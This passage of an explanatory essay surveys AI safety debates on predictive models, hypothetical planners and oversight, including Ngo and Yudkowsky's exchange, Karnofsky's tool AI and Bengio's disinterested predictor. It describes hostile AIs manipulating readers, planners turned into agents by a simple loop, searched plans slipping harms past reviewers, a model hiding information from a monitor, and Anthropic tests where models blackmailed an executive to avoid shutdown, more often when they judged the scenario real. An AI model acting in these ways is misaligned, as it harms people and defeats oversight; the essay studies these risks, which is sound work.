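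Researchers tried a small version with GPT-3.5. When they gave the model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by explaining that there is no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote something it presented as a full solution. The added detail changed which document seemed likely to follow, but didn't teach the model anything about alignment. The researchers couldn't tell whether the result was the model's best attempt.

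A prompt can describe only observations, such as a web page or a news report. It can't make the model treat the page as truthful. A page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might be a real textbook or an April Fools' joke. Training the model on text labelled with its date and web address would help the model distinguish the two, though it could still assign some probability to the label being fake.

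Because the model conditions on the text, it treats the text as evidence about what caused it, just as a closed bridge was evidence of a storm. If the text is an extraordinary piece of research, the model has to infer who or what wrote it.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely the work of exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly the work of a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the same will happen with research, so asking a language model for work that people are unlikely to produce may lead it to predict an AI's writing. They saw a hint of this when GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, it gave a person's name. Its fine-tuning to follow instructions may also have made it more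 likely to mention AI.

The danger is that the imagined author may be a hostile AI that writes in order to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. Let $q$ be the model's prior probability that such an AI already exists, $r$ the chance that it would arrange for the requested work $w$ to appear, and $p$ the chance that the work would appear without it. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hostile AI}\mid w)=\frac{q\,r}{q\,r+(1-q)\,p}.$$

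Hubinger and colleagues assume that a sufficiently capable AI could fake any observation people ask about, which would make $r$ close to 1. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the work appears without a hostile AI | Probability that a hostile AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A model that assigns some probability to a hostile superintelligence existing can guess what one would write, even if it has never seen one and isn't one itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher doing his best to say exactly what a malign superintelligence would say. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though he is only human.

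The value of $r$ needs the most justification, because a hostile AI that had taken over an imaginary world would have to care about deceiving readers in this one and guess what they were going to ask for. If only one such AI in a hundred would try, the odds are even when humans have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the requested work, instead of 1 in 1,000. People could then ask for harder work, but requesting something that humans have almost no chance of producing would still be unsafe.

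### Making the human author more likely

Since the result depends mainly on $p$ and $q$, most remedies try to raise one or lower the other. For example, people could ask about a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even one where a nuclear war has set back civilization but some safety researchers have survived. Nobody in that world is likely to build a dangerous AI while the research goes on. But the disaster is improbable, and an AI that already exists could fake the reports of it. If the work with a 1 in 10 chance in the table also requires a disaster with a 1 in 50 chance, the combination has a 1 in 500 chance, even if the researchers are just as productive afterwards. The probability of a hostile AI then rises from 1% to 33%.

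Training a model only on older data would reduce $q$, because that data contains less evidence that a powerful AI already exists, but the model would also lack newer information. Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from newer data, in the hope that the model would learn never to predict an AI's writing. They would have to catch nearly all of it, and a superintelligence could still get around the filter by persuading people to write what it wanted.

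Dividing the work into parts makes each request more plausible. If a project has two independent halves, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing, a request for the whole has a 1 in 10,000 chance and gives a 91% probability of a hostile AI. Requesting the halves separately lowers this to 9% for each request, or about 17% that at least one is affected, if the chances are independent. But Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding one prediction into the next request, because a year's research is even less likely to appear overnight than after a year. That rules out many problems in which each step builds on the last.

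Users could also let the model predict AI authors, but specify a scenario in which the leading companies build their systems by some reliable method, which makes those authors more likely to be safe. They would need a good idea of which method is reliable, and if they had that, they could use the method themselves. Users could instead ask only for machine-checked proofs. This limits the harm a hostile author can do, but very little of what people want from a powerful AI takes the form of a proof.

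The simplest remedy is to ask for less. Users could start with modest requests, gradually make them more ambitious, and stop when the answers stop improving, since going further adds risk and no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from such models. They thought it would fail for anything beyond what a conceivable human society could do. It might still be valuable within that limit, because people who need a plan this year could get one that would take a large group twenty years to write.

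Self-fulfilling answers are a problem in this setting too. A model that predicts the future may predict what its own readers will do, and its training data don't determine how it should treat its effect on them, because its predictions never influenced those data. Asking it to suppose that people ignore its output makes things worse, since people rarely ignore a powerful predictor and the model may infer a sinister explanation. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to have people commit to ignoring the output if a certain random number comes up, much like an erasure, and then have the model suppose that it did. But other AI systems in the imagined world might predict what the model would have said and show it to people anyway. They therefore conclude that the imagined world should probably contain no powerful AI at all, which makes that world even less probable.

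### Predictors with no stake in the answer

A different approach is to build a predictor whose answers don't depend on their effects, so that nobody has to hide them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a predictor, called Scientist AI. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The proposal relies on each question having one correct probability, given the data and the theories. A system trained to report that probability would not be free to choose an answer for its effects.

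The bank is a problem for this claim, because 2% and 99% are both correct if published. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with it by treating publication as an intervention. Let $Q$ be the predictor and $\tilde{Q}$ the forecast that people actually see. For a question $y$ in context $x$, the published value $q$ should satisfy

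$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ do(\tilde{Q}(y\mid x)=q)\big),$$

so that $q$ is still the predictor's estimate once it has taken account of the effect of publishing $q$. The question "what is the chance of a run if we publish 99%?" has a single answer, and so does the same question about 2%. A separate program, the scaffold, chooses which forecast to release, using explicit rules that people can audit. If no value satisfies the equation, it can look for one that comes close. In the example with the deposit guarantee it would announce 10%, which is 8 points too high and saves the bank.

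This moves the choice between a calm week and a run from the predictor to whoever writes the scaffold's rules. That is an improvement if people actually audit the rules, but the person who writes them now decides which outcomes the forecasts help bring about.

Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, to keep the predictor "disinterested". Training uses a fixed set of data and may not reward or select a predictor because of what its published answers cause. For example, developers couldn't compare saved versions after release and keep the one whose forecasts had come true most often, since that might favour a version that caused runs. They could, however, add the observed outcomes to the training data for a later predictor.

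The data also separate whether someone made a statement from whether it is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company declares its product safe, and the system records this as evidence that the company made the statement, leaving open whether the product is safe. This bears on the AI-author problem, because a user can ask whether a claim is true instead of what someone would write about it. But somebody still has to come up with the claims. The scaffold may get candidate plans from an untrusted AI agent and use the predictor to check them. Those plans would then have a real AI author instead of an imaginary one.

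The same kind of check applies to the predictor's own answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks how much it would raise the odds of some specified harm compared with staying silent, and withholds it if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could do serious damage only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way over many such checks, or by getting a few of them very badly wrong. Their central result is a bound on the probability that training produces a predictor like this:

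$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

The definition of $R$ groups all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

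The case for safety depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because coordinated errors are rare among random ones, and that $C$ is modest because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. These are reasons to expect small values rather than measurements of them. The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The 2025 proposal had already acknowledged that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

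### Doubts about disinterested predictors

Before the 2026 design, Hubinger and colleagues discussed "consequence-blind" predictors, which ignore the influence of their own answers, and thought it unclear whether training would produce one. A forecast can affect its own accuracy through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through the questions people go on to ask. Removing the reward for using these routes doesn't ensure that a model will ignore them. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by proposing to teach the model how to treat its influence. They would train it on questions about publishing its forecasts, including small artificial cases where a forecast changes the outcome. Only experiments can show whether what the model learns from small cases would carry over to a bank run.

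A predictor might also have information that its answers leave out. Bengio and colleagues would make it reason through explicit statements and give each one a probability, so that a chain of plausible steps couldn't easily lead to a false conclusion. They concede that information which doesn't fit into such statements could stay hidden, and for that case they rely on coordinated errors being rare.

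Building the system would take a lot of work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI the most complete framework it identifies for making AI safe by design, but notes that such methods usually differ greatly from how developers train leading models. The long-term plan is to train the predictor from scratch instead of adapting a language model. Bengio and colleagues describe what converting raw text into labelled records must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for doing it. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one of several layers of protection and proposes adding other controls that don't depend entirely on it.

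*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) questions the idea of an oracle more generally. It repeats an older argument that isolating a system does little good if its aims conflict with those of its users, a conflict that disinterested training is meant to prevent. It also argues that an oracle would be unlikely to remain the only one, since building the first would show that others were possible. The difficulty with a second oracle would then return. If two predictors publish forecasts about the bank, each has to allow for what depositors will read in the other's forecast, and the bound in Bengio and colleagues' paper covers only a single predictor.

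## Whether a plan that nobody has carried out is safe

People who ask a machine for a plan can still decide whether to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky argued for this arrangement in 2012, nine years before Ngo described the hypothetical planner. Karnofsky was then helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

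### Tool AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute hoped to find goals that would make it safe to let a superhuman AI act freely. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument that it was safe. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

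He wanted people to build AI that works like Google Maps. The map program considers many routes, scores each one by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking her. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both begin with the same step, and they differ in the next:

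1. Calculate which action would maximize some quantity $P$, given the data $D$.
2. A tool then shows the user the calculation, including the action's likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. An agent performs the action.

The tool is not instructed to maximize $P$ in the world, so Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to say that a tool wants anything. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. The proposal works only if programmers can separate the two steps. Karnofsky thought they probably could, because intelligence seems to involve listing and scoring actions before performing any of them, but he was not highly confident.

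One objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool would work with the data it already had and could print a suggestion to collect more. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that people in such a hurry would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* objected that this amounts to telling people not to build agents, and that this will not work once any student can afford the computing power.

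Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later that year, arguing that "show the user the calculation" hides most of the difficulty. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

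Designers could require explanations that people understand, but they would then have to define a good explanation. If they reward the planner for the accuracy of its readers' beliefs, it may choose reports that come true because people believe them, as a forecast of a bank run can. If they reward it only for good results, it may choose a false explanation that leads readers to a good result. Yudkowsky didn't deny that passing a plan through a person achieves something, but he said he had tried to work out exactly what and had not got far.

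### The exchange of September 2021

Ngo and Yudkowsky first discussed a system similar to Karnofsky's tool, which led them to the hypothetical planner. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how it would select those plans. He said that if a superintelligence designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether its DNA sequences go straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

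Ngo then changed the input to a situation that isn't real. His argument has three steps:

1. The system's plan would achieve the goal if that situation held and someone carried the plan out.
2. To find such a plan, the system has to reason about the consequences of actions.
3. The system is nevertheless not choosing its output as a means to a goal in the situation it is actually in. An agent is.

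In a summary two days later, Ngo wrote that the planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. He used "consequentialist" to mean a system that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and said that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he warned that training a system to plan for hypothetical situations might not produce one that cares only about them. An output that would kill the operators or damage their minds in the imagined situation might do the same to the real operators who read it. And if someone described the actual world to the planner as its hypothetical, the planner would become as dangerous as an agent, with no change to its internals. He concluded that the danger came from the structure of planning, not from caring about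 reality.

These replies are about different things, and each calls for a different safeguard. The reply about training concerns the planner's motives, which here means whatever the system selects its outputs for. The reply about harm to readers concerns the plan's content. The reply about giving the planner the actual world concerns how easily someone can convert it into an agent. A planner could be safe in one of these respects and dangerous in another.

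### What the planner selects its plans for

If Ngo's planner works as intended, it picks

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{M_h}\left[\,U\mid\text{someone carries out }p\,\right],$$

the plan with the highest expected score in the altered model, on the assumption that someone follows it. A system that wants a result in the real world picks

$$p^{\dagger}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\,U\mid\text{someone reads }p\,\right].$$

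Only the second system's choice depends on whether the reader will accept the plan. Suppose a dispatcher asks how to get medicine across the river and describes the real situation, so $M_h$ and $M$ are the same. Plan A is sound but tedious to read, while Plan B is worse but includes flattering remarks about her earlier decisions.

| | Chance of success if she follows it | Chance that she accepts it | Chance that she accepts it and it succeeds |
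|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Plan B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The hypothetical planner returns A. A system that chooses its text to get the medicine across returns B, and so does one that chooses its text to win acceptance. So a planner can be very good at finding plans and still have no reason to manipulate anyone. The engineer Eric Drexler drew the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that advice can be optimized for how well it would work if people took it, without being optimized to make them take it.

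The difficulty is getting a trained system to use the right column. Developers can run plans for a delivery route in a simulator and reward the ones that succeed there. They have no good simulator for plans to reform a health service, and the imagined situation never arises, so they would probably reward plans that experts like. Ngo raised this problem before Yudkowsky did, saying that if people train a system by giving feedback on its plans, nothing ensures that it learns to make good plans instead of plans that get good feedback.

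Yudkowsky's point about training applies even if the reward is exactly right. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people don't explicitly try to have as many as possible. Likewise, a system rewarded only for plans that work in simulations might come to value something else that produced good plans during training. This shows that the right reward doesn't guarantee the right motive, but not how often the wrong one would result. That depends partly on how trained systems treat situations they take to be unreal, which researchers can test.

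Ngo responded by asking how large the problem would be. He divided a plan into a part that cooperates with the people who carry it out and a part that works against them. Training might shrink the second part, for example by reducing every plan to a broad outline. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the two parts don't differ in kind and can't be separated cleanly, but he thought one could be much larger than the other. A system might spend 99% of its effort on its task and 1% on manipulating whoever would carry out the plan.

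Yudkowsky replied that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never completed such a thought. He is right that the share of effort is a poor measure, since choosing plan B over plan A might take the system no extra effort. But if the planner's score doesn't depend on whether its plan is accepted, it gains nothing from manipulating people even slightly. Ngo later suggested a better measure, which compares the extra reward a system gets from modelling people with the extra reward it gets from improving at engineering.

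Yudkowsky answered that evolution rewarded humans for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, never for building nuclear power stations, yet the resulting abilities were general enough for nuclear physics. This is a good reason to expect a skilled engineering system to be able to model people. Ngo's measure is still relevant to the separate question of whether the system would select its outputs for their effect on people.

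### Harm in the plan itself

Even a planner with ideal motives can return a dangerous plan. In the earlier factory example, locking the door keeps people from reaching the stop button and yields 90 paperclips instead of 30. If someone describes this factory to a planner as an imaginary case and asks how to make the most paperclips, the correct answer starts with locking the door to prevent shutdown. This is true even though the planner has no goals for any real factory.

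Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 debate, gave a similar example. Yudkowsky recalled it that November in a discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment. Someone planning to send a laser beam across a room has to keep fog from scattering it, and the same reasoning leads to stopping people from filling the room with fog. The more obstacles a planner can foresee, the more often some of them will be people, unless the goal gives weight to what those people want.

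The plan in Yudkowsky's example could harm its readers in two ways. It may be a recipe for something lethal, which would endanger anyone who follows it, whatever the planner was trying to do. Or the text may influence its readers' thinking in a harmful way. A hypothetical planner has a reason to produce such text only if the imagined situation includes people who read the plan and decide what to do, because persuading them raises its score. The same words might then persuade the real readers. Designers can remove that reason by stipulating that someone in the imagined situation carries out the plan exactly as written, but the plan could still be a recipe for something lethal.

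Shah at first took "the plan itself is dangerous" to mean that any plan for building powerful machines is dangerous, whoever writes it. He thought this was obviously false if the writer means well. He asked whether he or Soares, if they were smarter, could write a plan that would help an alien civilization and leave the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he would be able to but wouldn't be motivated to, and Yudkowsky gave much the same answer. Shah then decided they had meant that reading a plan doesn't make people safer if a hostile superintelligence chose it to be convincing.

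This agreement gives motives great weight but leaves out the paperclip case. In that case, the person who asked left something out of the goal, and the plan exploits the omission, even though the planner is not hostile and has not tried to convince anyone.

### From planner to agent in four lines

Write $\text{Plan}(s,G)$ for the plan that a hypothetical planner returns for situation $s$ and goal $G$. A short program turns the planner into an agent:

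1. Write a description $s$ of the current situation.
2. Ask for $p=\text{Plan}(s,G)$.
3. Perform the first step of $p$.
4. Go back to line 1.

If the goal is to deliver the medicine, the van starts out for the bridge. When the driver hears that the bridge has closed, the next description includes the closure, and the next plan sends the van to the ferry. The planner only answers a series of "what if" questions, and it needs no information about whether the situations in them are real. But the planner and the loop together pursue a goal in the real world, recover from setbacks, and will lock the door if that is the first step of the best plan.

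This loop has the same form as Holtman's factual planning agent. If the description in line 1 is deliberately false in some respect, for example because it leaves out the stop button, the loop becomes one of his counterfactual planning agents. The two designs called "counterfactual planning" can therefore use the same planner, and the difference between them is whether anything carries out line 3.

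Soares expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that it is, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being an agent. His point is strong as a claim about access, because if a developer's only safeguard is that the planner doesn't act, anyone with a copy can remove it. It is weaker as a claim about the planner left alone. A system that selects plans only for how well they would work if someone followed them has no reason to write that command itself or persuade someone else to write it. The separate argument about training is needed to show that the planner is liable to be dangerous already, and not just easy to convert into an agent.

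People do write such loops, often for ordinary reasons. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that he writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this safely took him long experience and many errors, and the programs still surprise him. Yudkowsky observed in 2012 that most software acts without waiting for human approval. A car's stability control can't wait for the driver to consider a suggestion, and a trading program has microseconds to place an order.

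Today's language models can both write plans and act as agents. A model can write a plan in a chat window for moving a company's database, and the same model can carry out the plan if a developer connects it to a program that runs its commands and returns the results. In some coding tools, the model first proposes changes and then makes them once the user approves, so Karnofsky's separation between planning and acting is a permission setting.

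However, developers also train many of these models on whole tasks with tools and reward them for finishing, rather than just adding a loop to a hypothetical planner. Ngo's hope in 2021 rested partly on systems that had learned mainly to understand the world and answer questions. When a model trained to complete tasks writes a plan that nobody will execute, it may select that plan exactly as Ngo's planner would, but the fact that it is only writing is no longer evidence that it does.

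### A person between the plan and the action

Suppose a manager has to approve each plan before line 3. The factory's goal counts only paperclips, but the manager also cares about being able to stop the machine. When she sees "lock the door", she can cross it out and accept 30 paperclips instead of 90. She can also notice that the situation in the request doesn't match today's. Her review is an improvement over a loop without approval, whatever the planner's motives, but it depends on her being able to recognize what is wrong.

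Some plans are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to show that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. To check the DNA sequence for a new protein, someone would have to make the protein. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky described a plan that no human could check, with megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place.

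Trial and error may not help with plans like these. People can't train an AI by having it build a billion such systems and labelling the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody would be left to do the labelling after the first fatal one.

Review also works less well on plans that come from a search. Suppose that one plan in a hundred contains a hidden harm, and that a reviewer notices it nine times out of ten and approves any plan in which she notices no harm. If the planner submits plans at random, the chance that the first plan she approves is harmful is about 0.1%. But suppose the harm is a shortcut that makes a plan score well, so that the ten highest-scoring plans all contain it. The planner submits these first, moving to the next each time she rejects one. If she still has a 90% chance of noticing the harm in each plan, independently of the others,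 she rejects all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and approves a harmful plan the other 65% of the time.

Using her rejections as training signals could make this worse, since the planner would learn which harms she misses. Ordinary training had a similar effect in the loan experiment described earlier, where the model learned to convey nationality through tone without the monitor catching it. A plan's wording gives a model at least as much room to hide information as a loan summary does.

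Ngo suggested limiting the planner's output to a short, high-level description. This would leave less room for hidden instructions, and people would have to work out the details themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a safe system with high-level output, such as one that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. He also asked why, if a short plan were useful, people had not already thought of it. His reply overlooks ideas that are hard to think of but easy to judge once stated. It does apply to short plans that people can't evaluate, such as an instruction to make a particular molecule.

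Reviewers also run out of time. If an agent takes 500 steps a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. Approving a long plan once would save time, but the reviewer would have to foresee every effect at the start, with no results to learn from. Karnofsky's warning about untested plans was about agents, but it applies equally to people who follow a long plan they don't understand. Checking only the steps that are hard to undo would save time with fewer drawbacks, if someone can identify those steps in advance.

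Some reviewers will want the harmful result. Shah suggested that people might carry out a narrow AI's plans to save the world but not to destroy it. Ngo disagreed, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy the world.

### Dangerous search or useful service?

Yudkowsky argues that the search itself is dangerous. He asks people to imagine a time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs would deceive or kill people nearby, even though the machine has no thoughts about deception or killing. He told Ngo that it is a fact about the world that killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips. A strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will find that fact, regardless of how the system works inside or what people call it.

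The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that danger requires malice or a sense of self. It is a weaker argument against the hypothetical planner, because it assumes that the time machine computes $p^{\dagger}$, so the machine already selects outputs for their real effects. A planner that computes $p^{*}$ would also find that killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, but it would put this in a plan for someone to read. Whether that is much safer depends on how well people review the plan.

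Yudkowsky's position also depends on what he wants the plans to do. He expected that within three months to two years of the first artificial general intelligence, too many people would be able to build one that destroys the world. He thought people could not prevent this unaided, so someone would have to use an early system to do it. In September he had allowed that a planner for hypothetical situations might be noticeably safer. In November, Shah summarized him as thinking that unexecuted plans were an improvement but not a big one. Yudkowsky objected that they were no significant improvement if humans were meant to save the world by carrying them out. He said that plans too weak to have superhuman consequences would be safe, but that an AI limited to such plans would be strategically equivalent to a rock.

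People who don't think an AI must be powerful enough to save the world can consider less capable planners. Shah argued that a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. A planner that can't carry out its own plans therefore has to be more capable before it becomes deadly, and he thought there was a fair chance that this restriction would be enough until AI could help secure the world.

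Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of safe and useful help with alignment research. Shah suggested an assistant that examines a neural network's components and gives them names people understand. Another assistant might rewrite the network as a readable program, and a third might search for inputs that make a system misbehave. People can test much of this work, for instance by running the readable program beside the original or trying the suspicious input. Yudkowsky replied that this kind of work had always been part of the plan. He expected it to give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop. His objection is about how much the help would achieve and has little bearing on Shah's claim that the help is safe.

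Soares told Shah that having a system output plans without executing them helps only very slightly. He agreed that the problem would be mostly solved if someone had a powerful optimizer that produced only plans that leave people able to correct them. But he thinks the hard part is aiming a powerful optimizer at anything in particular, including that kind of plan.

Drexler's 2019 report describes a way to avoid relying on a single planner whose goals must be exactly right. He observed that developers build AI systems to perform particular tasks, and argued that a growing collection of such services could give people superhuman help of every kind. Some services would develop new ones, and none would have to be a general agent with long-term goals of its own. A planning service would work on a bounded task with bounded resources. Several could propose competing plans, others could look for flaws,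 and people would choose among the plans. In the earlier example of ten harmful plans, a critic that caught half of the harms the reviewer missed would raise her chance of rejecting all ten from 35% to about 60% ($0.95^{10}$). This assumes that the critic's errors are independent of the planner's, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same model.

The services also have to stay bounded, but a company can connect a planning service to another that carries out plans. It has a commercial reason to do so whenever waiting for a person costs more than the occasional mistake. Drexler's argument shows that people could have the benefits of planning without a general agent, but not that they will choose to.

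The disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 could also check plans from an untrusted system. It could catch a dangerous DNA sequence that no human reader would recognize, if it has learned enough biology. Users would then have to trust the predictor's honesty and accuracy instead of the planner's goals. But the check protects only people who use it, and someone with a copy of the planner alone can still put it in the four-line loop.

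## What trained systems do with hypothetical situations

A programmer can close the bridge in the medicine planner by editing one entry in its world model. Because nobody can make that edit in a trained language model, people describe the closed bridge in words and have to infer from the output whether the model planned for the situation described, relied on what is normally true, or treated the request as a game.

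### Planning under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), researchers gave language models familiar tasks in two versions, one with the usual rules and one with a rule changed. For example, addition could be done in base nine, where 5 + 6 is written 12. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists 11 such tasks and three models, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The survey writes a task as a function $f_w$ that uses a world model $w$ to turn an input into an output. The changed version keeps the input and replaces the usual $w$ with an altered one, just as the medicine planner replaces $M$ with $M_h$.

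The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, with or without a prompt to reason step by step. Most of their scores were above chance, so they had some ability to work from a changed premise. GPT-4 did worse even though it usually passed a separate check of whether it had understood the new rule, so misreading is an unlikely explanation. The survey's interpretation is that the models often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well between tasks.

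Those models are more than three years old, and newer ones can plan for many hours in an invented situation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI simulated the computer network of a fictional company, did not plant a route through its defences, and told the models only what to take control of. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and combined what they learned. A configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI intended, and no human defenders responded, so the result is better evidence of sustained planning than of what would happen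 at a real company.

This test also differs in what it asks the model to suppose. The company was invented, but its computers followed the ordinary rules, so what the models had learned about real computers still applied. A model could do very well on this test and still plan badly when the supposition changes a rule, such as by letting a ferry sail in any weather.

### What a capable agent must have learned

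*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that people can recover this model just by watching which actions the agent chooses.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a table that gives the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to state $s'$.

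They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state never changes. The agent sees the whole state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the ferry and then the far bank, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must reach every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If $\delta$ is 0.1, its probability of reaching each goal is at least 90% of a perfect agent's.

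The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how likely a ferry crossing is to succeed. We tell the agent to press a red button and have at most 80 of the next 100 crossings succeed, or press a blue button and have more than 80 succeed. The agent can't change the ferry's luck, so if it is competent it presses the button for the likelier outcome. If crossings succeed 90% of the time, it presses blue. We then repeat the offer with higher thresholds, and it switches to red at about 90, which tells us that the probability is about 0.9. Doing this for every state and action fills in the whole table. The error in each estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ satisfies

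$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a crossing that succeeds with probability 0.9, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and goals up to depth 101 gives an estimate of that probability within 0.045 of the true value. Even an agent that does only half as well as a perfect one gives an estimate within 0.06.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, and a hypothetical planner is most useful in unusual situations. In the river example, the bridge closes in calm weather with probability 0.01. The first agent's error on that probability could be as large as 0.015, so the agent could have learned that such closures never happen and still satisfy the theorem.

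Agents that only pursue immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching states one step away while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The models recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

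Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, so that the agent may act partly at random and see only part of the state. With random actions, the result holds only if the agent does more than half as well as a perfect one, and the bound is looser, roughly doubling in the ferry example. An agent that acts partly at random therefore still has to learn how its environment works.

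The theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense. The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, whereas a system planning for a hypothetical situation has to deal with a changed one. The recovered table covers a closed bridge if that is one of the environment's ordinary states, but it may not help if the supposition changes one of the environment's rules.

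The table can leave cause and effect unclear. When two facts change in the same step, the table can be consistent with either one causing the other. The records of bridge closures and ferry failures were ambiguous in the same way, and the best plan depended on how that ambiguity was resolved. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes is more demanding than reaching new goals.

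The theorem shows that capable agents contain world models, but not that a system with a good world model must be an agent. It is therefore compatible with Ngo's hope for a planner that understands the world without pursuing goals in it.

### When a model recognises a test

A system that can plan for an unreal situation may not behave the same way in a real one. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how models behave in invented workplaces. In one scenario, a model read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. According to Anthropic's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested were sometimes willing to do serious harm when something obstructed their goals, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios,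 actions that could lead to someone's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests.

Some models wrote in their reasoning that the scenario was probably a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

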